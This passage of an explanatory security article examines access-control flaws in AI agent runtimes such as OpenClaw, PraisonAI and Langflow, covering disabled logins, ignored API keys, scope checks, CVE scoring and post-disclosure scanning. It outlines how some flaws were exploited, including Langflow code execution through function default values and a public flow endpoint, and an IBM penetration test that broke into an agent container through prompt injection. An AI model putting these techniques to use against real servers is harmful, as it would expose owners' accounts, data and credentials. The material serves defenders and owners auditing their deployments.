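# Access-control failures in AI agent runtimes: missing logins, trusted claims and faulty role checks

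## What an agent runtime is and where it checks its callers

An AI agent runtime is the server software that connects a language model to tools. A language model only produces text. The runtime passes messages to it, picks out the tool calls in its output and carries them out, for example by running a shell command, opening a file or sending an email. The runtime uses its owner's accounts and passwords, so anyone who can give it instructions can act with the owner's permissions. Access control is the set of checks that decide who may give it instructions.

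An access-control failure lets an attacker in at the server, so a more careful model does not fix it. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the model by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it later reads.

Several of the best-documented failures concern OpenClaw, a free personal agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine and answers through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its earlier names can confuse readers of older material. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, give its first name as Clawdbot, but Willison (2026) found two earlier names in the project's version history. It began as Warelay on 24 November 2025, became CLAWDIS on 3 December, and became Clawdbot only in January 2026. According to OpenClaw, the assistant inside the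 software was called Clawd from 25 November, which may explain the confusion over the first name. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. OpenClaw announced with the last change that the project had more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Three parts of OpenClaw matter for access control. Channel adapters connect it to messaging platforms, one per platform. The gateway is a long-running server that accepts connections and controls what each caller may do. A local execution process runs commands on the user's machine. Other runtimes have a similar layout. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals*, for example, describes a gateway that links the agent Hermes to more than 20 messaging platforms.

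### One request, from message to action

Suppose the owner types into Telegram, "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail and save it in the Invoices folder." The Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of approved senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts the message in the gateway's queue. The runtime then builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message, and sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's servers.

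The model replies with a tool call, here a mail search. The runtime performs the search and returns the result, and the exchange repeats until the model has saved the file and written an answer. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw handles some tool calls, such as file reads and web fetches, inside its own process, and forwards commands for the host machine through the gateway to the local execution process. At the end, the runtime sends the answer to Telegram and stores the conversation, the results and its logs. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its account of the workflow.

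The owner's message contained no mail password because the runtime already had one. The mail provider received a valid login to the owner's account, and would have received the same login if a stranger had written the message. The runtime, or a system in front of it, therefore has to check who is asking before the request reaches the provider. This check can happen at five points: the network address, the caller's login, the assignment of a role, the permission for each tool, and the rights of the process that does the work.

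### The five checks

Normally, only programs on the same machine can reach a server that listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every address the machine has, including any that faces the public internet. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway uses loopback on an ordinary computer and 0.0.0.0 inside a container, because forwarded traffic could not otherwise reach it there. On any address other than loopback, the gateway will not start until the owner has configured a login.

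Loopback gives weaker protection when a reverse proxy (a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on) runs on the same machine, because a stranger's connection then arrives from 127.0.0.1.

The login establishes who is calling. An app or command-line program that connects directly to the gateway presents a password or token. For a chat message, the messaging platform has already authenticated the account, and the adapter relies on the sender identity that the platform supplies. Under the default policy in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an unknown sender receives a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores that sender until the owner approves the code.

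Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They placed just over half at these two entrances, with 121 at the gateway's connection interface and 119 at the messaging channels. A recurring cause they found on the messaging side was that adapters recognised senders by identity fields that can change on the platform.

After the runtime identifies a caller, it has to assign the caller a role. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, a client declares its own role and rights when it connects. An "operator" controls the gateway, and a "node" is a device, such as a phone or a Mac, that offers commands to it. The declaration is only a request, because a gateway that accepted it without checking would let callers choose their own rights.

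Each tool needs its own permission check, since a caller who may ask about the weather should not necessarily be able to change the server's settings. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, only the owner may use one tool, also named `gateway`, because it can read a configuration that may contain secrets and can start software updates. Sometimes the check must consider the content of a request as well as the name of the operation. In OpenClaw, a caller with the right to send chat messages can send an ordinary one, but needs administrator rights to send one containing the command to change the configuration.

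OpenClaw has had to fix this check. According to OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, versions up to 2026.2.17 recognised owner-only tools by name but did not enforce the restriction on every path, so approved senders other than the owner could reach some of them. Version 2026.2.19 moved the rule into one central policy. Docker's agent software, according to its documentation, instead applies "deny" rules before "allow" rules and leaves anything not covered by either to the session's safety mode.

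The model's judgment cannot replace these checks. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

The remaining check is the operating system's limit on what the runtime's process can do. It does little to keep a stranger out, but it restricts what the stranger can reach after the other checks fail. OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval by default, which its developers describe as intended behaviour for a machine with a single trusted operator. Owners can confine tools to a sandbox.

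If an agent is weakly confined, an intruder who breaks into it can reach data outside it. In a penetration test described in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, IBM researchers Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) broke into the container of a proprietary assistant that fixes bugs in GitHub projects. From there they could reach cloud storage holding copies of other customers' repositories. They got in through prompt injection, but an intruder who got in because a login was missing would have had the same access. An agent process often has access to a mailbox, a shell and a scheduler as well, which is one reason the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in an ordinary web server.

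### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorization decides what that caller may do. A server can get either one right and the other wrong.

A household server might have two users: Ana, who owns it and may do anything, and Ben, who may only read the calendar. If the server checks passwords correctly but its delete function requires only that the caller be logged in, Ben can erase the calendar. This is an authorization failure, and stronger passwords would not prevent it because authentication already works.

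In another version, the delete function refuses everyone except Ana, but the server takes the caller's name from a field that the caller fills in. Ben writes "Ana" and erases the calendar. The rule about who may delete is correct, but the server applies it to a false name.

Programs often authenticate to a runtime with a bearer token, a secret string that gives its rights to anyone who presents it, including someone who has copied it. To limit what a copied token can do, a server can attach scopes, which are named sets of rights, to a connection or token. The main scopes in OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* are "read", which covers status and conversation history; "write", which covers sending messages and using tools; and "admin", which covers configuration and includes every other scope.

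OpenClaw's scopes do not limit a program that presents the gateway's shared token over HTTP. The program receives the full default set of rights, including administrator rights, even if it asks for fewer. Scopes can narrow HTTP requests only when the gateway has another basis for the caller's rights, such as an identity supplied by a trusted proxy. OpenClaw describes scopes as guardrails among people who already trust one another, and recommends separate gateways for people who do not. Public databases list cases where a caller gains access to a scope it was not given as vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw has changed its code to fix them, although its description of scopes leaves that classification open to question.

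### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if it grants access when something is missing, switched off or broken. It fails closed if it refuses access in the same situation. The difference can be a few characters of code. This check fails open:

```
expected = settings.get("token")
if expected and request.token != expected:
    return reject(request)
return run(request)
```

This one fails closed:

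```
expected = settings.get("token")
if not expected or request.token != expected:
    return reject(request)
return run(request)
```

When the owner has set a token, the two versions behave identically, so a test with a token in place will not reveal the fault. When the owner has not set one, `expected` is empty. The first version then skips the comparison and runs every request, which is unsafe but appears to work. The second rejects every request, and the owner soon notices.

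Even the second version can fail if the secret is easy to guess. For example, a script that copies an unset variable into a settings file may write the word "undefined", which a simple check would accept as the token. OpenClaw's gateway now refuses to start if the secret is "undefined", "null", blank or a placeholder from its published examples.

Lists of forbidden items also fail open, because they allow anything missing from them. OpenClaw once used a hand-written list to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, the list did not keep up as developers added new settings to the software, and a manipulated model with access to the owner-only `gateway` tool could change the ones they had missed. In current versions, that tool cannot write configuration.

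### Names for weaknesses, and scores for flaws

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of common software weaknesses, the CWE list. Four of its entries recur in agent runtimes:

- CWE-306, missing authentication: the software performs a sensitive function without establishing who asked for it.
- CWE-1188, insecure default: the software starts with an unsafe setting that its developers expect the administrator to change.
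- CWE-290, identity spoofing: a caller gets past authentication by imitating a trusted person, program or address.
- CWE-863, incorrect authorization: the software checks the caller's rights and reaches the wrong answer.

A server can have a login and still fall under MITRE's *CWE-306*. The guidance reproduced in GCVE's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* warns that developers sometimes protect the main channel but open a second, unprotected one. Insecure defaults usually arise because developers want a product to work as soon as it is installed and assume that the administrator will tighten the settings later, according to MITRE's text in CVEFeed's *CWE-1188* (2019). PraisonAI, another agent framework, shipped with a server whose login was switched off in the code.

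A CWE number refers to a kind of mistake, while a CVE number refers to one disclosed vulnerability, so that vendors, researchers and administrators can be sure they mean the same one. A CVE number does not indicate whether anyone has exploited the flaw or how many running copies of the software have it.

Many CVE records also include a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand and how much harm follows. A formula converts the answers into the score, which therefore depends heavily on how the scorer assumes the software is used.

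Two OpenClaw flaws from April 2026 both let a caller exceed its scope but received very different severity scores. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), fixed in version 2026.3.24, let a client with "write" rights change the list of people who may message the agent, which only administrators should be able to do. It scored 7.1, or High. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) let a request that had declared only "read" rights obtain "write" rights inside a plugin. It scored 2.0, or Low. Some of the gap arose because the scorers rated the harm high for the first flaw and low for the second. They also treated the first as a network attack and the second as a local attack that depends on particular conditions. The second advisory describes OpenClaw as a "user-controlled local assistant", which does not fit well when the owner has opened the gateway to the internet.

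Both sets of answers also record no harm to any system beyond the vulnerable one, which is a narrow reading for an agent. A stranger added to the list of approved senders can instruct a program that may have access to the owner's email account, but the published score is the same whether or not it has that access.

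## PraisonAI: a server shipped with its login switched off

PraisonAI is a free, open-source Python framework for running teams of AI agents. The owner describes the agents, their tasks and their tools in a settings file, usually named `agents.yaml`, and PraisonAI runs them as one workflow. By August 2026, it had more than two million downloads and over 600 releases in the previous year, according to *PraisonAI*, its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

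PraisonAI includes several server programs that let other software start a workflow over a network. One of them, an older server that the project kept alongside its newer commands, shipped with its login switched off in every release from 2.5.6 to 4.6.33. The security researcher Shmulik Cohen discovered and reported the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). Version 4.6.34 fixes the flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2026-44338.

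### The check that always passed

The older server did have a login routine, but two values in its source file kept the routine from doing anything. The advisory in OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) identifies them. In outline, the code looked like this:

```
AUTH_ENABLED = False
AUTH_TOKEN = None

def check_auth():
    if not AUTH_ENABLED:
        return True
    # otherwise, compare the caller's token with AUTH_TOKEN
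```

The server had two protected routes (a route is a server address and the action the server performs when someone requests it). Both called `check_auth()` first. Because `AUTH_ENABLED` was false, the function returned True for every caller without reaching the comparison. The values were written into the source file, so the server failed open even if the owner had forgotten nothing, and an owner who wanted a login had to edit that file.

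When an owner launched the file directly, the server listened on 0.0.0.0 rather than a loopback address, which would have limited the damage. Owners were exposed only if they started this server or deployed a similar one from the project's sample configuration, not simply by installing PraisonAI.

### What a stranger could do

The route `/agents` returned the workflow file's name and a list of the agents, and `/chat` started the workflow. The advisory's author confirmed the flaw by running the shipped server code with a stand-in for the agents. Both routes answered successfully without a token.

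A stranger could use `/chat` to run the workflow in `agents.yaml`, but not to talk to the agents. The server checked only that the request contained a field called `message` and ignored its contents. The damage therefore depended on what the owner had configured the workflow to do.

Suppose the owner's workflow reads the day's support tickets, uses a model to summarise them and posts the summary to Slack. If a stranger sends the message "delete all tickets", the server runs this workflow as usual and deletes nothing. Each request posts an extra summary, charges the owner's model account and returns the workflow's result to the stranger, which may include what customers wrote. A stranger who could also submit a ticket might do more by hiding instructions in it and then starting the workflow, but only if the model followed them.

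In *CVE-2026-44338*, an analysis for the cloud-security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) considers running up the owner's model bill the easiest abuse. Clark also notes that PraisonAI workflows often have access to a shell, a code interpreter or files. A stranger who triggered such a workflow could make the agents repeat any action the owner had set up, but could not choose the commands.

### The generator and its disputed repair

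PraisonAI also has a deployment command that generates the source code for a new API server from the owner's settings. The generated code includes the same two login values. If the settings did not mention a login, the command wrote `AUTH_ENABLED = False`.

According to *CVE-2026-47393*, an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, PraisonAI versions before 4.6.40 still generated servers without a login, and 4.6.40 fixes this. By that account, the earlier repair fixed the older server but not the program that generated new servers with the same flaw. Owners who upgraded to 4.6.34 could have kept deploying unprotected servers.

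According to PraisonAI's documentation, generated servers have required a bearer token since 4.6.34, an earlier version than the CVE entry gives for the fix. The evidence for the later version is thinner than the CVE entry suggests, because the full advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *PraisonAI `deploy --type api` emits a Flask server with authentication disabled*, reports a test of version 4.6.33 alone. The advisory treats that as the latest release on 16 May 2026, although DepScope's *praisonai*, a package-tracking page, had already listed 4.6.35 on 3 May. However, PraisonAI's *Deploy* still listed the login as off by default in late May. These sources do not settle whether versions 4.6.34 to 4.6.39 generated servers with the login off, so an owner should treat 4.6.40 as the first safe version for this flaw.

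In the repaired design, a generated server that starts without a token creates a random one and prints it in the owner's terminal, so the product still works on first launch. The owner can turn the login off with a single setting. PraisonAI's migration notes offer this, combined with listening on 0.0.0.0, as a "quick fix" for existing deployments. The notes warn that it removes the protection, and an owner who applies the fix recreates the original flaw.

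### A safe default and an unsafe sample

In version 4.6.33, a generated server had no login by default, but it listened only on the local address 127.0.0.1 unless the owner chose another. PraisonAI's sample configuration also disabled the login, with `auth_enabled: false`, and opened the server to the network with `host: 0.0.0.0`.

New users tend to copy samples because they do not yet know what each line does, so a sample can matter more than the default. Clark adds that the generated configuration gave the owner no warning. The sample also complicates the fix, because it sets both values explicitly and a new default applies only to values the owner's file doesn't set. An owner who upgrades PraisonAI but keeps the copied file may still have an open server, which is why Clark recommends auditing existing deployments as well as upgrading.

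### Why the scores were 7.3 and 9.8

CVE-2026-44338 scored 7.3 (High). CVE-2026-47393, which describes the same disabled login in the generator's output, scored 9.8 (Critical). The scorers agreed that an attack works over a network and needs no special conditions, existing account or action by the owner. In the CVSS 3.1 formula, these ease-of-attack ratings contribute about 3.9 points to each score.

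The rest of the gap comes from the expected harm. MITRE's *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* (2026) lists the effects of CVE-2026-44338 on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which together add about 3.4 points. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) lists all three as high for CVE-2026-47393, which adds about 5.9.

The two advisories also differ on what a caller controls. According to the advisory for the older server, the caller's message had no effect and the harm depended on the workflow. The advisory for the generator describes a server that passes the caller's input to agents that can use tools such as a shell, with the owner's model keys in the same process. High ratings make sense if that description is right. But the test behind it only checked the generated source code for the login values. It did not start the server or send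 it a message, so it confirmed that the login was missing but not that a stranger could instruct the agents.

The "network" rating is also debatable for the generator. It fits the sample configuration, but the quick start in PraisonAI's *Deploy* ends with a server on 127.0.0.1. Both scores depend on assumptions about a typical installation, so an owner with an open server would learn more from `agents.yaml` than from either score.

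### Login off, login optional, login ignored

The login was off in the older server and the generator's output. PraisonAI's call server, which lets other programs list, inspect and start agents, made the login optional instead. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47396* (2026), it checked tokens if the owner had set one and admitted everyone otherwise. Version 4.6.40 fixes this. Before the fix, owners could close the hole by setting a token, if they knew they needed one. PraisonAI's gateway is stricter and will not start on an outside address without a token, according to an advisory on the website of the security company Corgea.

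A missing login check is harder to notice when the owner has configured a login and the server ignores it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55528* (2026) describes this flaw in AgentServer, a PraisonAI component that agents use to exchange events. AgentServer accepted an `auth_token` setting, but none of its routes checked it. Version 1.6.58 of the `praisonaiagents` package, released together with PraisonAI 4.6.58, fixes the flaw.

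SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55528* explains that the server's information page displayed the token as three asterisks, the usual way of hiding a stored secret, which made the setting appear to work. But anyone who could reach the server could listen to the agents' events, including users' prompts and the input and output of tools. They could also send false events to every connected agent, and the agents' code would act on them if it handled events of that type. The developers had written a correct token check elsewhere in the same package and applied it to another server.

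AgentServer accepted requests with a wrong token or no token, as well as those with the right one. An owner who tested it with only the right token would have seen it work and missed the fault.

The command meant to replace the older server had the same flaw. The advisory for CVE-2026-44338 had called `praisonai serve agents` safer because it listened on 127.0.0.1 by default and supported an `--api-key` option. Clark advised owners to move to the newer software for the same reasons. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-55534* (2026) reported that the command accepted the key but ignored it. That record lists the affected versions as those from 4.6.34, the release that repaired the older server, up to the fix in 4.6.58, while DevGuard's *GHSA-r7v3-x45f-g7hp* (2026) lists all versions before 4.6.58.

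The advisory in DevGuard's database includes a test showing that the server ignored its API key even when one was set. The tester ran the real server code with `--api-key` set and a stand-in for the agent. Requests with no key, a wrong key or an empty token all reached the stand-in. Neighbouring routes in the same process refused callers without a valid token, but that token came from a different setting, so `--api-key` had no effect there either.

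This flaw also gave a stranger more control than the original one, because `serve agents` passed the caller's text to the agent as its instruction, while the older server discarded it. The DevGuard entry still has the same 7.3 score as CVE-2026-44338 and the same three low ratings for harm. According to the entry, owners who believe that a key protects the server may deliberately open it to the network. The advice to prefer `serve agents` was still sound for servers left on the default loopback address, but owners who changed the address and relied on the key had no protection.

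SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55538* describes the same command ignoring its `--api-key` option and credits the report to Cohen, who had reported the flaw in the older server. The ignored key appears to be the same fault under another CVE number, so counting CVE entries would overstate the number of separate mistakes here.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-34953, affected PraisonAI's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. The server required a token but accepted any string. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34953*, it treated any token missing from its internal list as valid, and the list started out empty. Version 4.5.97 fixes this flaw.

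### What Sysdig's decoys recorded

Sysdig runs decoy servers across several cloud providers to measure how soon after an advisory someone starts looking for the flaw. A decoy has no real users, so requests to it normally come from people or programs that are searching for servers. Clark does not say how many decoys Sysdig runs or how many received the requests for PraisonAI.

GitHub published its advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. At 17:32 a program using the name CVE-Detector/1.0 sent about 70 requests in roughly 50 seconds from a rented cloud server, looking for common weak points such as exposed password files and administration pages. Eight minutes later it sent a similar number of requests aimed at AI agent software. At 17:40:55, three hours, 44 minutes and 39 seconds after the advisory was published, it requested `/agents` without a token. It repeated the request 37 seconds later.

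The scanner never requested `/chat`, so it never triggered a workflow. Clark interprets the visit as a validation step, in which an attacker confirms that the login is missing, records the server as vulnerable and leaves the attack to other tools. That is plausible, but a researcher or a commercial scanning service could have sent the same requests. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* opens by referring to "exploitation attempts" but goes on to describe reconnaissance, which is all the decoys recorded.

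The advisory probably prompted the scan, but the evidence does not prove it. The second pass included a version file specific to PraisonAI, so whoever built the scanner had that product in mind. But the pass also covered addresses that belong to MCP servers and other agent software, and Clark does not report whether the same scanner had visited before 11 May.

Clark sees the case as part of a wider trend that includes attacks on Langflow and other AI tools, and argues that AI now lets attackers turn patches into working exploits within minutes. The PraisonAI scan is weak evidence for that claim about AI because there was no exploit to develop. The advisory named the vulnerable route, and testing it took one ordinary request without a token.

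GCVE (2026) lists an estimated chance of about 0.8%, as of 9 October 2026, that someone would exploit CVE-2026-44338 in the next 30 days. The estimate comes from a statistical model called EPSS and does not indicate whether anyone had already exploited the vulnerability.

### When the clock started

The interval of less than four hours depends on counting from GitHub's entry of 11 May. Information about the flaw was public earlier.

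| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 May | 4.6.33 is the current release, according to OSV |
| 3 May, 06:35 | DepScope lists 4.6.35, one version after the fix |
| 8 May, 13:35 | The official CVE record appears |
| 8 May, 14:14 | A US agency tags the project's advisory as containing an exploit |
| 8 May, 14:16 | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes its entry |
| 11 May, 13:56 | GitHub publishes the advisory in its central database |
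| 11 May, 17:40 | The scanner requests `/agents` on a Sysdig decoy |

The CVE record already listed both routes, the affected versions and the fixed version. The agency in the table, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tagged the link to the project's own advisory. That tag suggests that the advisory, including its demonstration of the flaw, was readable on 8 May. The first targeted request came about 76 hours after the CVE record.

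DepScope's listing implies that the fixed release, 4.6.34, came out between 1 and 3 May, at least eight days before the scan. This contradicts Clark's statement that 4.6.33 was still the latest release when the advisory appeared and that every up-to-date installation was therefore vulnerable. Anyone comparing the two releases could have spotted the fix from early May.

GitHub's date still matters to some owners because its automatic alerts to software projects draw on the central database. An owner who relied on those alerts may have had less than four hours between the warning and the first scan. But that figure understates how long an attacker takes to respond to public information. It also comes from one scanner's visit to decoys, so it doesn't show how many real servers were open.

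### Why the logs show nothing unusual

A server with its login off has no failed login attempts to record, as one with a working login would. It handles a stranger's request the same way as the owner's, and the application logs both as successful requests of the same kind. In the older PraisonAI server, the resulting work also looked the same, because the server ignored both callers' messages and ran the same workflow.

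Clark therefore recommends looking for intruders at the network's edge, for example in the logs of a reverse proxy or web firewall, which can show requests to `/agents` or `/chat` without a token, or requests from CVE-Detector/1.0. A missing token is an imperfect sign of an intruder here, since the owner's own programs did not need one either and may not have sent it. It is a more useful sign for AgentServer and `serve agents`, where owners who had set a secret would normally have configured their programs to send it. A request without the secret would then stand out in any system that recorded whether requests included it.

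Unexpected charges on the model account, files the owner did not create, or connections the agents do not normally make may also point to runs the owner did not start. Clark suggests reviewing model bills from 11 May 2026 onward and replacing any passwords or keys mentioned in `agents.yaml`. Given the earlier publication dates, the review should go back to at least 8 May. Going back to 1 May would also cover the days when only the fix was public.

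## Langflow: functions left outside the login

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents on a visual canvas. The user drags in components, such as a model, a document search or a chat window, and connects them into a workflow called a flow. Each component is a piece of Python code that the user can edit and that the Langflow server runs.

Unlike PraisonAI's older server, Langflow had a working login, with user accounts, passwords and API keys (a kind of bearer token). But some of its functions required neither a login nor an API key, and two of those ran code that a stranger supplied.

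Langflow by design lets every logged-in user run Python on the server without a sandbox, according to *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025), an analysis for the security company Horizon3.ai. Sunkavally therefore doubted four earlier vulnerability reports, which seemed to assume either a server with no login or an attacker with an account. Sunkavally looked instead for a vulnerability that someone without an account could exploit while the login was switched on.

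### A code checker that ran the code

Langflow can check a component's code for errors. In versions before 1.3.0, the function that did this accepted requests from anyone (CVE-2025-3248).

The checker picked out two kinds of statement from the submitted text. It imported any modules that the code asked for. It then passed each function definition to `exec`, a Python command that runs text as a program. This looks safe, because Python runs the body of a function only when something calls it. But some parts of a definition run immediately:

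```
def show_time(now=read_clock()):
    print(now)
```

Python calls `read_clock()` as soon as it processes this definition, to get the default value for `now`. It does the same with decorators, expressions written above a function to modify it. An attacker could put a command in either place, and the checker would run it. Sunkavally used the flaw to read the server's environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), which included the administrator's username and password.

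Sunkavally does not say whether anyone deliberately left the checker open without a login. A function that only inspects text needs little protection, and the developers may have thought the checker was such a function. They overlooked that it also executed part of the text.

Version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, required users to log in before using the checker. The checker still executed definitions, so a logged-in user could exploit it as before, but such a user could already run code by editing a component.

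### A public chat link that accepted a new program

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in the function that runs public flows. A Langflow user can mark a flow as public and share a link to it, for example to put a chatbot on a website. Visitors have no accounts, so this function cannot require a login.

The researcher who found the flaw describes it in an article for HackerNoon. Langflow had two functions for building a flow, one for logged-in users and one for the public. Both accepted an optional field called `data`. In outline, both worked like this:

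```
if data is None:
    flow = load_saved_flow(flow_id)
else:
    flow = data
build(flow)
```

The field lets someone working in the editor test a changed flow before saving it. On the public function, it let a visitor replace the owner's flow with another, including the Python code of its components.

Suppose a shop publishes a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. When a visitor sends a question, the server normally loads the shop's flow and answers. But if an attacker includes a flow definition in the request, the server builds that flow instead. The attacker's code runs during the build, before any chat begins, and can access everything the server process can.

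The attacker needed the ID of a public flow, which appears in shared links, and a cookie containing any text. The attack worked in all six of the finder's tests on version 1.7.3. According to the code in Corgea's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, a copy of the project's advisory, the server also treated the build as the flow owner's.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) classifies the flaw partly as missing authentication, but missing authorization is a more accurate description. The function correctly required no login, since anonymous visitors may run a flow, but it should have prevented them from writing one. The advisory therefore recommended removing the `data` field from the public function.

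Sources disagree about which release fixed the flaw. The finder lists 1.8.1 as the last affected version, while NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) also lists 1.8.2 as affected and gives 1.9.0 as the fix. Owners should treat 1.9.0 as the first version safe from this flaw.

### Automatic login as the administrator

When the setting `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` was on, Langflow's editor signed in every visitor as the superuser, Langflow's name for the administrator. The setting was on by default until October 2026. An early edition of Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in* explains that it kept the behaviour of versions before 0.5, which had no login.

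The default changed in stages, which the editions of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* describe:

| Version | A visitor who opens the editor | A program that calls the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1.5 | Becomes the superuser | Needs no login |
| 1.5 | Becomes the superuser | Needs no login, but the owner can require an API key |
| 1.6 to 1.12 | Becomes the superuser | Needs an API key |
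| 1.13 | Must sign in | Needs an API key or, for some functions, a login session |

The API key required from version 1.6 gave little protection while automatic login was on, because a stranger could open the editor as the superuser and create a key.

Langflow's automatic-login function gave anyone who could reach the server a superuser token valid for 365 days, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), published on 2 July. The server also had loose rules about which websites could contact it, so a malicious site might collect the token through a visitor's browser. IBM, which publishes Langflow's security bulletins, treated this as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103, and scored it 9.8. It affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

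IBM lists 1.10.1 as the fix but does not explain what changed. The automatic login function is still present in 1.13, where the documented recovery step for locked-out owners is to turn it back on temporarily and request a superuser token from it. Upgrading to 1.10.1 may therefore not keep strangers out of a server if its owner left automatic login on.

Langflow announced version 1.13 on 22 October 2026. According to its release notes, the official Python packages, source archives and Docker images now turn off automatic login. The server also will not start until the owner has set a superuser password.

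Upgrading does not secure every existing server. According to the 1.13 edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, an explicit `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true` in an old settings file overrides the new default, much as PraisonAI's copied sample files did. Switching the setting off also does not revoke earlier sessions and API keys. A stranger who obtained a 365-day token in June 2026 could therefore still use it in May 2027, unless the owner replaces the key that signs Langflow's tokens.

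The automatic login setting also affected ownership checks. An advisory reproduced by Corgea describes code that looked up a flow by its ID and checked who owned it only when automatic login was on. On a server with separate accounts, where automatic login was off, a logged-in user could read, change or delete someone else's flow. The fix applied the ownership check to every request.

### How far the first repair reached

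The 2025 repair added a login requirement to the code checker, but this probably achieved little on servers with default settings. According to Langflow's documentation, API requests needed no authentication before version 1.5, and automatic login stayed on by default for another year and a half. The repair did protect owners who had switched automatic login off. Sunkavally believed that most Langflow servers on the public internet were set up this way, but gave no count.

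Two later vulnerability records concern the same checker. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) describes a flaw in it that attackers can exploit without logging in. Resecurity describes CVE-2026-0770 similarly and lists versions up to 1.7.3 as affected, even though version 1.3.0 had added a login requirement. SonicWall reports that the attack works whether automatic login is on or off, so automatic login alone would not explain how attackers still got in. This report contradicts what Sunkavally and the finder of CVE-2026-33017 say about the 1.3.0 fix, and the published descriptions do not resolve the conflict.

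SonicWall also describes a later fix that stops the checker from running default values. This protects better than a login because it works no matter who calls the checker.

The finder of CVE-2026-33017 argues that Langflow's developers fixed one function in 2025 without checking others that also passed a caller's text to `exec`. The evidence supports this, because the public function did the same thing, and comparing it with the counterpart that requires a login was enough to reveal the fault.

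Requiring a login for every function would not necessarily have prevented the second flaw, because public flows would have needed an exemption and the fault lay in what the exempt function accepted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21445* (2026) is better evidence that Langflow did not require a login by default. That advisory, published nine months after version 1.3.0, lists several functions with no authentication, through which strangers could read users' conversations and transaction histories and delete messages. A server that refuses every request without a login, unless a developer has marked the function as public, would have blocked this access.

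Langflow also had a flaw in the function that serves profile pictures. This function cannot require a login because the login page displays the pictures. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), it did not check that the requested file was in the picture folder. A stranger could use it to read other files, including the key that signs Langflow's login tokens, and then forge a token for any account. Version 1.7.1 fixes this, and 1.9.0 strengthens the check.

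In August 2026, IBM disclosed a similar problem in public functions that let agents call one another. According to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), anyone could run code through them if the owner had enabled the feature and published an agent that needed no login.

Another bulletin, issued on 28 October, six days after the change of default, lists two more flaws that an attacker can use without an account, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026). One lets the attacker bypass security checks, and the other lets them run code. Both affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and are fixed in 1.13.0, so owners should run that version or later.

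### The maintainers' response

Both finders had to contact Langflow's maintainers more than once to get a reply. Horizon3.ai reported the flaw in the code checker on 22 February 2025 through GitHub's private reporting system. It then tried a public issue, a bug-reporting service and email before DataStax, a company backing the project, acknowledged the report on 26 February. The developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it on 31 March.

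The report on public flows arrived on 25 February 2026. The maintainers replied on 10 March, after reminders, and merged a fix the same day. They then closed the advisory without publishing it. The finder objected that this would leave users without automatic alerts and the flaw without a CVE number. The maintainers reopened and published the advisory, and the maintainer handling the case acknowledged being new to the process. Langflow has since moved vulnerability reports to IBM's programme on HackerOne, a bug-reporting service.

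The current design is stricter. According to the 1.13 documentation, anonymous callers can run a public flow but cannot submit flow data or change its components. Their requests run under a separate identity that cannot access the owner's credentials or files unless those are also shared publicly. From version 1.13.2, webhooks (addresses that outside services call to start a flow) always require the flow owner's API key, even if an old setting exempts them.

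By default, anyone can still register an account, but it stays inactive until a superuser activates it. Activation matters because active users can still run code by default. Owners can block custom components, but the August bulletin also listed a flaw that let logged-in users bypass the block. According to the documentation, these restrictions do not fully isolate users from one another.

### What attackers did

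Attack reports often mix scanning (looking for servers that have a flaw), attempted exploitation (sending an attack) and compromise (a successful attack). The Langflow evidence goes further than the PraisonAI record, in which a scanner only confirmed that a login was missing.

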